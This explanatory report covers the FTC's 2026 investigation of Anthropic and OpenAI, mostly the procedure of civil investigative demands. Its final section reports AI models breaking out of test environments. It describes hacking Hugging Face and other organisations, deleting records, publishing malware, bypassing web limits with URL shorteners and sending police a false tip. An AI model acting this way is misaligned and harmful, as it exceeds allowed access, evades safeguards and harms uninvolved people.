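# The FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic executives (October 2026)

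## What the FTC demanded and how the investigation began

On October 26, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent demands for testimony to executives of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. The demands are part of an investigation into whether AI companies have harmed consumers. An FTC spokesperson disclosed them to the news site Axios the same day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not say who they were or where they worked. The FTC had sent demands for documents to Anthropic and its rival OpenAI on October 14.

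The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. In consumer cases it relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce that covers AI companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the agency.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off the present commercial race in AI. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that the public can use as a chatbot and that businesses build into their own software. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and it published its prospectus on the day the FTC demanded testimony. Trading began on November 19.

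Both companies had dealt with the FTC before. In July 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page letter, which Fortune (2023) described as part of an inquiry into whether the company had broken consumer-protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information through ChatGPT. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The order to Anthropic did not concern the behavior of its models.

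### Summer 2026: the start of the probe

The FTC has not said exactly when it opened the investigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* put the opening in the summer of 2026. Other reports tried to date it relative to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

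Accounts differ on when the probe began. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that it predated OpenAI's disclosure. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, wrote that it began even earlier, before the OpenAI model went rogue. In a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an unnamed senior FTC official said only that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the breach and that the breach made the matter more urgent, which does not establish that the probe had already begun.

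The reports don't establish whether the FTC opened its investigation before the disclosure or only had concerns by then. If it opened the investigation in the summer and before the disclosure, it did so in June or the first weeks of July. Something other than the best-known incident would then have prompted it, and nobody at the agency has said what. If the FTC only had concerns at that point, the simpler explanation is that it opened the investigation because an AI system broke into another company's servers. Where the reports give a source for the early start, it is someone inside the agency, which benefits from appearing to have acted before the incident became news. Still, nothing in the reports contradicts the early date.

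### September 30: the investigation becomes public

The New York Post broke the story on Wednesday, September 30. According to Walker's summary, the Post reported that Ferguson was drafting civil investigative demands (CIDs) that would force AI company executives to produce documents and answer questions under oath about how safe their models are. A CID is a compulsory FTC order for documents, written answers or testimony, and journalists often call it a civil subpoena.

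Confirmation of the investigation followed within hours, from sources with differing authority to give it. An agency spokesperson confirmed it to Axios, and CBS News also attributed its confirmation to the agency. Reuters cited an unnamed senior official. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) relied at first on "a source familiar with the investigations". The Washington Post also cited an anonymous senior official, who, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), would not go on the record because the FTC had not made the investigation public.

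The evidence that the probe exists is therefore the agency's own statement, while most of the detail about its scope came from unnamed officials. The official who spoke to Reuters said the probe was industry-wide and focused on the dangers that AI technology might pose to consumers, and that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony. Constantin (2026) raised the possibility of testimony in a headline the same day, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. The plan to compel testimony was thus public almost four weeks before Anthropic's executives received their demands.

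That official also named METR, a nonprofit research group that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes at the developers' invitation. Its part in the investigation is unclear. Capelouto and Gold listed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI as a subject of the probe. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a secondhand account of the CBS and ABC reporting, included it only among the organizations from which the FTC planned to request information. METR seems more likely to be a source of information than a subject, because it evaluates other companies' models and has no chatbot of its own to sell. But this is a guess based on METR's work, and the FTC has not explained its interest.

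Bot Mutiny noted that neither CBS nor ABC described any specific acts under examination or named every company covered. The official in ABC's report mentioned only unfair or deceptive acts, which is the statutory phrase, and potential harm to consumers.

The announcement came in the same week that OpenAI said it would halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety testing. OpenAI said this on Monday, September 28. On Tuesday, the heads or representatives of the top AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump at the White House to police themselves, on terms that Walker judged similar to what they were already doing. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Later that day, Vice President JD Vance suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC would still have a part to play if companies fell short. The FTC's investigation was in the news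 the next morning. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described it as the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

Ferguson's remarks partly explain the apparent contradiction between Tuesday's pledge of self-regulation and Wednesday's federal investigation. At a Reuters event the week before, Ferguson warned that established companies could enlist Washington to "build a wall and a moat around their existing technologies", meaning new rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. According to Walker, Ferguson also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting such rules. But in the same week, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when their instructions to AI agents in cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. Together, these remarks amount to a position against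 new AI legislation and in favor of applying existing laws to AI companies, which is consistent with an investigation under Section 5. Raw Story concluded that the inquiry gave the administration a useful talking point against those in Congress and the industry who want a new regulatory framework.

### October 14: the demands for documents

Two weeks later, on Wednesday, October 14, the FTC sent CIDs to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported them the following morning on the word of an unnamed "person familiar". According to that person, each CID ran to more than 50 pages and covered four kinds of documents:

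- records concerning security incidents
- records of safeguarding practices
- marketing materials
- documents detailing the company's privacy policies

The same person said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products and would later send demands to "third party AI organizations". The person didn't name any of these organizations, and the description would fit METR and many others.

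An FTC spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies to gather information about potential consumer-protection violations, but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency has therefore confirmed only the two recipients and the general purpose. The length of the CIDs and the list of documents came from one anonymous person who spoke to one reporter. Several outlets carried the list, which can make it look better supported than it is, but CBS News and Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, both credited Axios for it.

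Curi's October 26 article still gives the list modest support, though well short of confirmation. The article, based on a conversation with an FTC spokesperson, repeats the four categories without attributing them to anyone. The agency had an easy chance to say so if the earlier list was badly wrong. The later article gives the length as 50 pages, while the earlier one has "more than 50".

If the list is right, the FTC asked for incident records and information on safeguarding practices, which cover what happened inside the companies and what they did to prevent it. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which cover what the companies told the public. Investigators could compare the companies' public statements with their internal records and look for discrepancies. But the FTC could just as well be gathering a broad range of material at an early stage, and a request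 for marketing materials is not evidence that any advertisement was false.

The headline on Curi's October 15 article refers to "safety incidents", while the description of the CIDs refers to "security incidents", and the difference could be important. A safety incident, in the sense most relevant here, is an event in which an AI model acted outside what its developer intended or allowed. In ordinary corporate usage, a security incident is a breach by outsiders, such as stolen passwords or leaked customer data. The distinction is less clear for the events of the summer, because AI models did the breaking in. CBS News reported that both companies had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. Whether the FTC asked only about such cases, or also about hackers getting into the companies' own systems, depends on how the CIDs define their terms, and no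 outlet has published those definitions.

The Washington Post obtained and published the FTC's letter to OpenAI in July 2023, so the public could read the agency's questions. Only four phrases from the 2026 CIDs are public, though the CIDs are more than twice as long as that letter, if the source is right about the page count.

On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, separately from the FTC's investigation, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The week before, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force had told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. It was responding to what Curi described as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems (the quotation marks are Curi's). Ferguson, whose agency was demanding incident records from Anthropic, co-chairs the Force and was therefore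 also helping to set the administration's policy on how companies should report incidents.

### October 26: the demands for testimony

The agency was more open about the next step. This time an FTC spokesperson, rather than a person familiar with the matter, said that the agency had sent testimony demands to Anthropic executives. The spokesperson also made the statement about individuals at other AI companies.

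The second statement is ambiguous. The spokesperson referred to other "companies", in the plural, but according to Curi, OpenAI was the only company besides Anthropic to have received a demand for documents that month, as of October 26. Taken literally, the statement means the FTC had demanded testimony from someone at a company from which it had not yet, as far as the public knew, demanded documents. The plural may also have been loose phrasing that covered only OpenAI staff. "Individuals" is also vague and could include engineers, former employees or chief executives. Anthropic remains the only company that the FTC has confirmed by name as a target of the testimony demands.

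Curi called the new demands an escalation, and they did raise the pressure on Anthropic, which was pitching investors that day on one of the largest share offerings in history. But the demands are weak evidence of what the FTC had found. On September 30, officials had described the plan to take testimony, and the anonymous source had repeated it in mid-October. Twelve days is also a short time to gather, hand over and read the documents called for by a 50-page order, and the FTC has not said whether Anthropic had produced any by then. The agency was more likely following its original plan than responding to something in Anthropic's files.

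### How the companies responded

When the investigation became public on September 30, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters or CBS, and neither responded to Walker at Axios.

After the October 14 civil investigative demands, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety remained a top priority and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc, who quoted the statement on October 17, noted that no statement from Anthropic had appeared in the reports.

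In its only reported comment, dated October 26, Anthropic said the investigation could result in significant costs and in changes to the design of its models. Curi placed the remark beside the company's pitch to investors, and it reads as a warning to them about how the investigation might affect the business. The comment does not indicate whether Anthropic accepts the demands, considers the investigation fair, or intends to resist any part of it.

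### What is still not public

The FTC has not named the Anthropic executives who must testify, so it is unclear whether they include the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also has not released its questions or any hearing dates. Most importantly, the conduct under suspicion is unclear, because no official has publicly tied the investigation to a particular incident at Anthropic, marketing claim or group of injured customers. The FTC has not accused the company of breaking the law.

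News searches on December 6, 2026 found no report on the investigation dated after October 27 and no account of a hearing. METR was a planned recipient on September 30, but the October coverage does not list it among the actual recipients. The lack of news is only weak evidence that the investigation has stalled, because FTC staff question witnesses in private. Anthropic's executives could have testified in November without any news report of it.

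## How the FTC compels documents and testimony

The FTC can issue a CID without a judge's approval. The agency drafts it, a commissioner signs it, and a recipient who objects must first raise the objection with the agency. But the FTC needs a federal court to punish anyone who ignores a CID. Court fights are slow, so both sides have reasons to bargain.

### What a CID is

Congress gave the FTC the power to issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) in 1980. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC may issue a CID when it has reason to believe that a person may hold documents or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. "Person" includes human beings, companies, associations and other legal entities. A single CID can demand documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects.

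The FTC can send a CID to anyone it has reason to believe may know something useful, including a bystander. To file a complaint, it needs reason to believe that someone broke the law. The officials' plan to demand information from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, is therefore not evidence that they suspected METR of anything. At least legally, the same is true of the demand to each Anthropic executive.

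Every CID must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it, so Anthropic should know more than the public about what the FTC suspects, though perhaps not much more. Under the FTC's procedural rules as of May 2025, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Title 16*, the agency can give notice of an investigation's purpose and scope by attaching the resolution that authorized it, and such resolutions can be very general. The lists of documents and questions are probably a better guide to what the staff are looking for.

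When a company answers a civil investigative demand (CID) for documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that it has produced everything the CID calls for. If the company withholds privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, it must list each item in a log. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), the log must give each item's date, authors, recipients and the factual basis for withholding it, and the responsible attorney must vouch for the log. Unless the CID's instructions allow it, the company may not black out other passages merely because they are commercially sensitive.

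### How a CID differs from other demands

The press calls the CID a "civil subpoena", which is close enough for most purposes. But the FTC can also issue actual subpoenas, which its rules reserve for other work, such as antitrust. When it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, the rules let it compel documents or testimony only through a CID.

The FTC also issues orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which require companies to file reports for a study of a market or business practice. In January 2024, it sent 6(b) orders about AI partnerships to five companies, including Anthropic. It gave them 45 days to answer and asked, among other things, how the investments affected product releases and competition. In September 2025, it sent 6(b) orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, about the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.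 Anthropic was not among the seven. The agency said then that 6(b) studies have no "specific law enforcement purpose".

Unlike an order for a study, a civil investigative demand (CID) is meant to find out whether someone has broken the law. The two can overlap, since the FTC said in 2024 that findings from its AI study could inform later action. Anthropic had earlier been ordered to provide information for a study of the industry, but in October 2026 the FTC was investigating the company's own conduct.

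A court subpoena requires an existing lawsuit. Lawyers for either side can usually issue one, and a person who ignores it without adequate excuse immediately risks contempt of court. If someone ignores a CID, the FTC must first get a court order enforcing it, and the person risks contempt only by disobeying that order.

Depositions are sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before trial in a lawsuit. Both sides attend and may question the witness. When FTC staff question someone under a CID, no opposing party is present and nobody cross-examines the witness. The FTC's rules allow depositions with cross-examination in some investigations, but not in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices.

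A congressional committee can also compel testimony, normally to inform legislation or oversee the government. Its hearings are often public and televised. If a witness defies a committee's subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department, or it can go to court. An executive who testifies to the FTC does so in private, to lawyers who may be preparing a case.

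### The resolution and the signature

FTC staff cannot issue a CID on their own. The commissioners must first adopt a resolution that authorizes compulsion, and then at least one commissioner must sign each demand. The law forbids them to delegate the signature.

In 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 for a resolution that authorizes compulsory demands in nonpublic investigations involving AI. It covers products and services that use AI, such as Claude and ChatGPT, as well as those that companies claim to have made with AI or to be able to detect it. The resolution runs for ten years, so it was in force in October 2026 unless the commissioners had withdrawn it.

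The FTC has not disclosed which resolution it used for these CIDs. If it relied on the 2023 resolution, it needed no new vote, and Ferguson could have signed every demand alone. The commissioners might instead have adopted a narrower resolution for this investigation. Anthropic would then know more about the investigation's target and have a firmer basis for arguing that a particular question falls outside the resolution.

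### Service, the meeting with staff and the petition to quash

The deadlines run from service, the formal delivery of the demand. FTC investigators can serve a person by handing over the document or by sending it by registered or certified mail to a home or principal place of business. Service by mail legally occurs when the document is mailed. Curi reported that the FTC "sent" the testimony demands on October 26 but did not say how. If the FTC used certified mail, service took place that day. If an investigator had to find each executive in person, it may have come later.

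Next, the recipient has to meet FTC staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving the demand or before the deadline for a petition, whichever comes first. The recipient must bring people who know enough to settle practical problems, such as someone who knows how the company stores and searches its electronic records. At this stage, senior FTC officials can change the terms of a CID in writing, including by dropping requests and extending dates, without a vote of the commissioners.

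The commissioners will not consider a petition from a recipient who skipped the meeting. If the recipient attended, they will consider only the objections it raised there, except in extraordinary circumstances.

In a petition to quash, the recipient asks the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand. The petition is limited to 5,000 words, not counting exhibits, and counsel must attach a signed statement describing the attempt to reach agreement. FTC staff may then send the commissioners a reply without showing it to the petitioner. While the petition is pending, the deadline for the challenged parts of the CID is suspended, but the recipient must comply with the rest.

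The commissioners have 40 days to rule on a petition. The FTC extended the limit from 30 days in *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (Federal Register, 2015). Missing the deadline has little consequence, since the FTC explained when it adopted the 30-day limit that a late ruling would not automatically grant or deny the petition. If the commissioners deny a petition, they set a new date for compliance.

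The FTC both issues the demand and rules on the recipient's objection to it. A recipient who loses ordinarily cannot go to court at that point, and generally has to refuse to comply and wait for the FTC to sue. Some recipients who claim that an agency is retaliating against them for their speech have tried to get into court sooner.

### The calendar for Anthropic

The statute and the rules give a recipient 20 days from service to file a petition, or less if the CID calls for compliance sooner. The dates below assume that the FTC served each set of demands on the day it sent them and granted no extensions. Under the FTC's general rules, a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. This affects the testimony demands because the twentieth day after October 26 was Sunday, November 15.

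| Step | Document demands, October 14 | Testimony demands, October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to meet FTC staff | October 28 | November 9 |
| Last day to file a petition to quash | November 3 | November 16 |
| Last day for a ruling on a petition filed at the deadline | December 14 | December 28 |

Both petition deadlines fell after Anthropic published its prospectus and before its shares began trading on November 19. The company therefore had to decide whether to challenge the FTC while it was marketing its shares to investors.

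A petition would have been public, because the FTC places petitions and its rulings on them in its public records, except for information to which it has granted confidential treatment. Fortune (2022) reported that the public got confirmation that the FTC was formally investigating Amazon's Prime subscription service only when the agency released Amazon's petition in 2022. A petition from Anthropic could likewise have revealed who had to testify and about what during the share offering.

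By December 6, no news report had mentioned a petition from Anthropic or any of its executives. That makes a public challenge by the normal deadlines less likely but doesn't rule one out. Amazon dated its petition August 5, 2022, and according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Accuses FTC of Harassing Bezos in 'Burdensome' Probe* (2022), the filing became public ten days later. With the same delay, a petition filed on November 16 would have become public on November 26.

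Deadline extensions are a bigger reason for caution. Amazon's petition came at least 36 days after the FTC sent the company's executives their demands in June, probably because staff had given Amazon more time. FTC officials can grant extensions without announcing them. If they gave Anthropic's executives the same 36 days, the petition would have been due on December 1 and might not have become public by December 6.

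Even if nobody filed a petition, Anthropic's lawyers may have persuaded FTC staff to drop topics, postpone hearings or take fewer witnesses. The lack of a petition also wouldn't show that anyone has testified, since an executive can let the deadline pass and then refuse to appear. Doing so is risky, because judges have often declined to hear objections that the recipient did not raise with the FTC first.

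### In the hearing room

The FTC calls the questioning an investigational hearing. It takes place in a judicial district where the witness lives, does business or is present, unless both sides agree on another place. An FTC official puts the witness under oath, and a stenographer records the testimony.

The official must exclude everyone except the witness, the witness's lawyer, FTC staff and the person recording the testimony. Others can attend only if both the official and the witness agree. If an Anthropic executive hires a personal lawyer because the executive's interests may differ from the company's, Anthropic's lawyers have no automatic right to attend, which could cause some friction inside the company.

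Witnesses can refuse to answer a question only by invoking a constitutional right, such as the right not to incriminate themselves, or another legal privilege, such as the one that protects confidential talks with a lawyer. They cannot refuse because a question seems irrelevant or embarrassing, or because the answer would reveal plans for an unreleased model. Witnesses or their lawyers can briefly object on the record, but the witness must then answer unless the objection is based on a privilege.

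The privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so Anthropic as a company cannot invoke it. If an executive invokes it, FTC officials can ask the Attorney General to approve an order that compels the testimony in exchange for immunity. Prosecutors could not use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, in a criminal case against that executive, except in a prosecution for lying under oath or otherwise disobeying the order. The FTC and the Justice Department would be unlikely to take that step unless they wanted the information more than they wanted to prosecute the executive.

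The statute lets a lawyer for a witness testifying under a CID advise the witness in confidence about any question, whether or not the witness asks for advice. In some other hearings, the FTC's rules forbid such conversations while a question is pending, except about privilege, but that restriction does not cover testimony under a CID. After the questioning, the lawyer can ask to have the witness clarify answers, and the official would normally agree. The FTC can discipline a lawyer who obstructs the hearing.

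### Who may see the transcript

The witness can read the transcript and correct it, even in substance, but must give reasons. The original answers stay visible beside the corrections. If the witness hasn't signed after 30 days, the FTC official signs instead and notes why the witness didn't.

Witnesses can normally buy a copy of their transcript, but for good cause the FTC can limit them to reading the official one. That stops a witness from passing a transcript to colleagues who have yet to testify. FTC staff can use one executive's testimony when they question the next, and if two Anthropic executives remember an incident differently, the staff will know before the executives do.

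The FTC Act keeps the transcript confidential outside the agency, and the public cannot get it through a freedom-of-information request. But the FTC can share the transcript with other federal and state law-enforcement agencies that promise to protect it, and cannot cite confidentiality to withhold it from Congress. The FTC can also use the testimony in its own case, where parts may become public. Sharing with states may matter to OpenAI in particular, since eight states are already suing the company.

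### Named executives and company witnesses

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) for testimony to a company or an individual, and the difference affects the choice of witness and the value of the answers.

When the FTC demands testimony from a company, it describes the topics and the company picks the witnesses, who can be officers, directors, managers or anyone else who agrees to testify. The witnesses have to prepare, because they must testify to everything the company knows or could reasonably find out about their topics, and their answers bind the company. For example, Anthropic might send a careful security engineer to explain how it isolates models during testing.

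An individual who receives a CID cannot send someone else to testify. They testify from personal knowledge about which warnings reached them, what they decided, and whether they approved a public statement. For example, FTC staff would need to question a chief executive directly to find out whether that person had read an incident report before making a claim about safety.

Curi reported demands for testimony from "Anthropic executives" and from individuals elsewhere, wording that suggests the FTC addressed the demands to particular people. The wording could also describe, though less naturally, a demand that Anthropic choose executives as its witnesses. Demands to individuals would suggest that FTC staff want to learn what certain people knew, whereas a demand to the company would be a more routine way to learn how Anthropic works. The FTC can use both in the same investigation.

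### What a court would ask

If a recipient refuses to comply, the FTC's general counsel can ask a federal district court to enforce the CID. The agency can file where the recipient lives, does business or can be found. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the federal court there is an obvious choice. A recipient who loses can appeal, and disobeying the court's final order is contempt.

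Judges defer heavily to the FTC when deciding whether to enforce its demands. The basic test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for reports from salt producers. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC does not have to show that anyone probably broke the law, because the investigation is meant to find that out.

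Relevance is an easy test to pass because judges measure it against the resolution behind the investigation. Under a resolution as broad as the 2023 one on AI, most questions about how Claude behaves and how Anthropic tests and describes it would be relevant. Anthropic might have a better chance of challenging questions about models it never offered to the public, though the FTC could reply that those questions bear on what the company told customers about safety.

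A recipient can separately object that a demand is too burdensome, but that objection is hard to win. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that some burden is expected in any investigation, and that the recipient must show that complying would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the normal running of its business. A 50-page document demand may be expensive for Anthropic and still fall well short of that standard. So would taking up a day or two of an executive's time, unless the company had something more to complain about.

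Senior executives have tried to resist testifying by invoking the apex doctrine, which judges often apply in private lawsuits. It protects people at the top of an organization from depositions when they have no special knowledge and others could answer instead. Whether the same protection should apply to a government investigation is less clear, and this was essentially the issue when the FTC demanded testimony from Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy.

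### Amazon in 2022

The FTC was investigating whether Amazon had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to leave. In June 2022 it sent CIDs to Bezos, Amazon's founder and former chief executive, to Jassy, who had succeeded him the year before, and to 15 other senior executives.

Amazon, Bezos and Jassy asked the commissioners to cancel the demands. They argued that FTC staff had "identified no legitimate reason for needing their testimony", since other witnesses and documents could supply the same information and more. According to PYMNTS, Amazon said that briefing Bezos and Jassy on "granular" details of the business would take a great deal of their time, and that the demands had no purpose except to harass its top executives and disrupt its operations. Amazon also complained that the FTC had served demands at employees' homes. The statute specifically allows service by mail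 at a person's home, which weakens that complaint as a legal objection.

The argument about other witnesses was better. The people who had designed the cancellation page would know more than Bezos about how it worked. But the FTC couldn't ask them what Bezos or Jassy had known about customers' complaints, or whether either had rejected a clearer design because it would reduce subscriptions. Documents might or might not answer those questions, and Amazon wanted the FTC to accept in advance that they would.

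On September 21, 2022, the commissioners refused to cancel the demands. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2022), they ordered all 17 executives to finish testifying by January 20, 2023. The ruling came 47 days after the date on the petition, a week over the 40-day limit, but the delay had no apparent effect on the ruling's legal force.

Silicon UK's *FTC Says Amazon's Bezos, Jassy Must Testify In Antitrust Probe* reported that the FTC gave Amazon more time to prepare, even though it found that Amazon had not proved the schedule unduly burdensome. The FTC also narrowed some provisions that it agreed were too broad. The new deadline fell 24 weeks after Amazon's petition. On the same timetable, a petition that an Anthropic executive filed on November 16 would have delayed the end of testimony until early May 2027.

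The FTC sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023 and later added three executives as defendants, though neither Bezos nor Jassy was among them. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle. The case also rested on internal documents, so the settlement can't be credited to the testimony alone. But the case shows that the FTC can demand executives' testimony a year before it sues, and that it can sue individuals as well as the company.

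### Musk and Twitter in 2023

Twitter was in a weaker position when the dispute over Elon Musk's testimony began. In May 2022 it had paid $150 million and accepted a new FTC order to settle charges that it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses people had supplied for account security. Musk bought Twitter that October and cut its staff heavily, and several senior privacy and security executives left. The FTC began checking whether the company was still complying with the order and sought to question Musk.

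In July 2023 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or loosen the 2022 order and to stop Musk's deposition. It said that bias had tainted the investigation and that the FTC's demands were so numerous that they amounted to harassment. The Justice Department, representing the government, replied that Musk had personally made decisions affecting privacy and security. If so, he was the best witness available, and the argument that lower-level staff could answer instead was weak.

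Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied X Corp.'s request in November 2023, so the FTC could keep seeking the testimony. In February 2024, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote to Congress with an example of why Musk's instructions had mattered. She said Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's systems, and that longtime security employees had stepped in to limit that access.

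X Corp. could go to court before the FTC did because a judge had approved the 2022 settlement and there was already a case to file in. Anthropic has no known FTC order of that kind, so its executives would normally have to start with a petition to the commissioners, as Bezos and Jassy did. But the FTC also lacks the continuing power to monitor Anthropic that it had over Twitter, so it would have to justify its questions by the scope of the present investigation alone.

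## The safety incidents behind the investigation

The FTC has not said which incidents it is examining. It is probably looking at those that became public between July and October 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted on real websites and servers without permission. Most public information about these incidents comes from the companies' own reports.

In the cases the companies have described in detail, the models were undergoing tests or working for the companies' own staff, not for customers. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack, often with its usual safeguards switched off to see what it could do without them. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. This is harmless as long as the model can reach only machines set up for the exercise, but in several tests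 in 2026 it could also reach the internet.

### ChatGPT users

The clearest harm to a company's own users came from OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The leak became public in late September.

Of the incidents, this one most resembles an ordinary consumer-protection case, because people had entrusted the images to the company whose models leaked them. The leak involved 53 images, a small number for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Mills did not say whether the affected people used free or paid versions.

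Anthropic has not reported a comparable leak from Claude's customers. The company wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the machines it used for those evaluations had no access to customer data.

### Hugging Face and other organizations

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but did not know whose model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI said the attack came from its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the system took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

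OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills. According to Mills, hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board and broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it was the most severe incident the company had seen.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On July 24, the second day of the review, Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' real systems. The review covered 141,006 test runs. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Each incident involved a different model:

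- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. With credentials from one of them, the model got into a security company's database.
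- An internal research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release, broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic also described these four models and their long sessions to investors in the prospectus it published on October 26. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

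Anthropic's account of these events became more serious between July and September. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. It did not disclose until September that the model had deleted records, though it may not have known about the deletion in July.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. It had first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty test setup, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints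 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The revised explanation is worse for Anthropic because a model's tendency to explain away evidence could cause trouble outside the tests, whereas a company can fix a faulty test setup by disconnecting the machines. Anthropic considered such trouble unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack and released models have safeguards that the tested models lacked.

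A month later the company described less severe cases, some of which arose from much more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers four kinds of behavior:

- running commands on someone else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that was restricted or available only for a fee
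- using URL-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's web access

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university. Anthropic named only two of the organizations involved: da.gd, a URL-shortening service whose operator had contacted the company, and the Philadelphia Police Department, which disclosed its own case in a press release the same day. Anthropic withheld the other names, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". For most of the cases, no public statement from the organization involved is available to check that judgment, though it may well be right.

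### Private individuals

The Opus 4.7 incident probably affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic. The model downloaded "user data" in bulk, which suggests that some of the several hundred rows were about the attacked company's users. Those users could not have foreseen that an AI developer's test might expose their information.

The false homicide tip could also have affected private individuals. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to the public, submitted it through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

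The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip was too vague to point the police toward anyone, but it could have wasted a detective's time and given a victim's relatives false hope.

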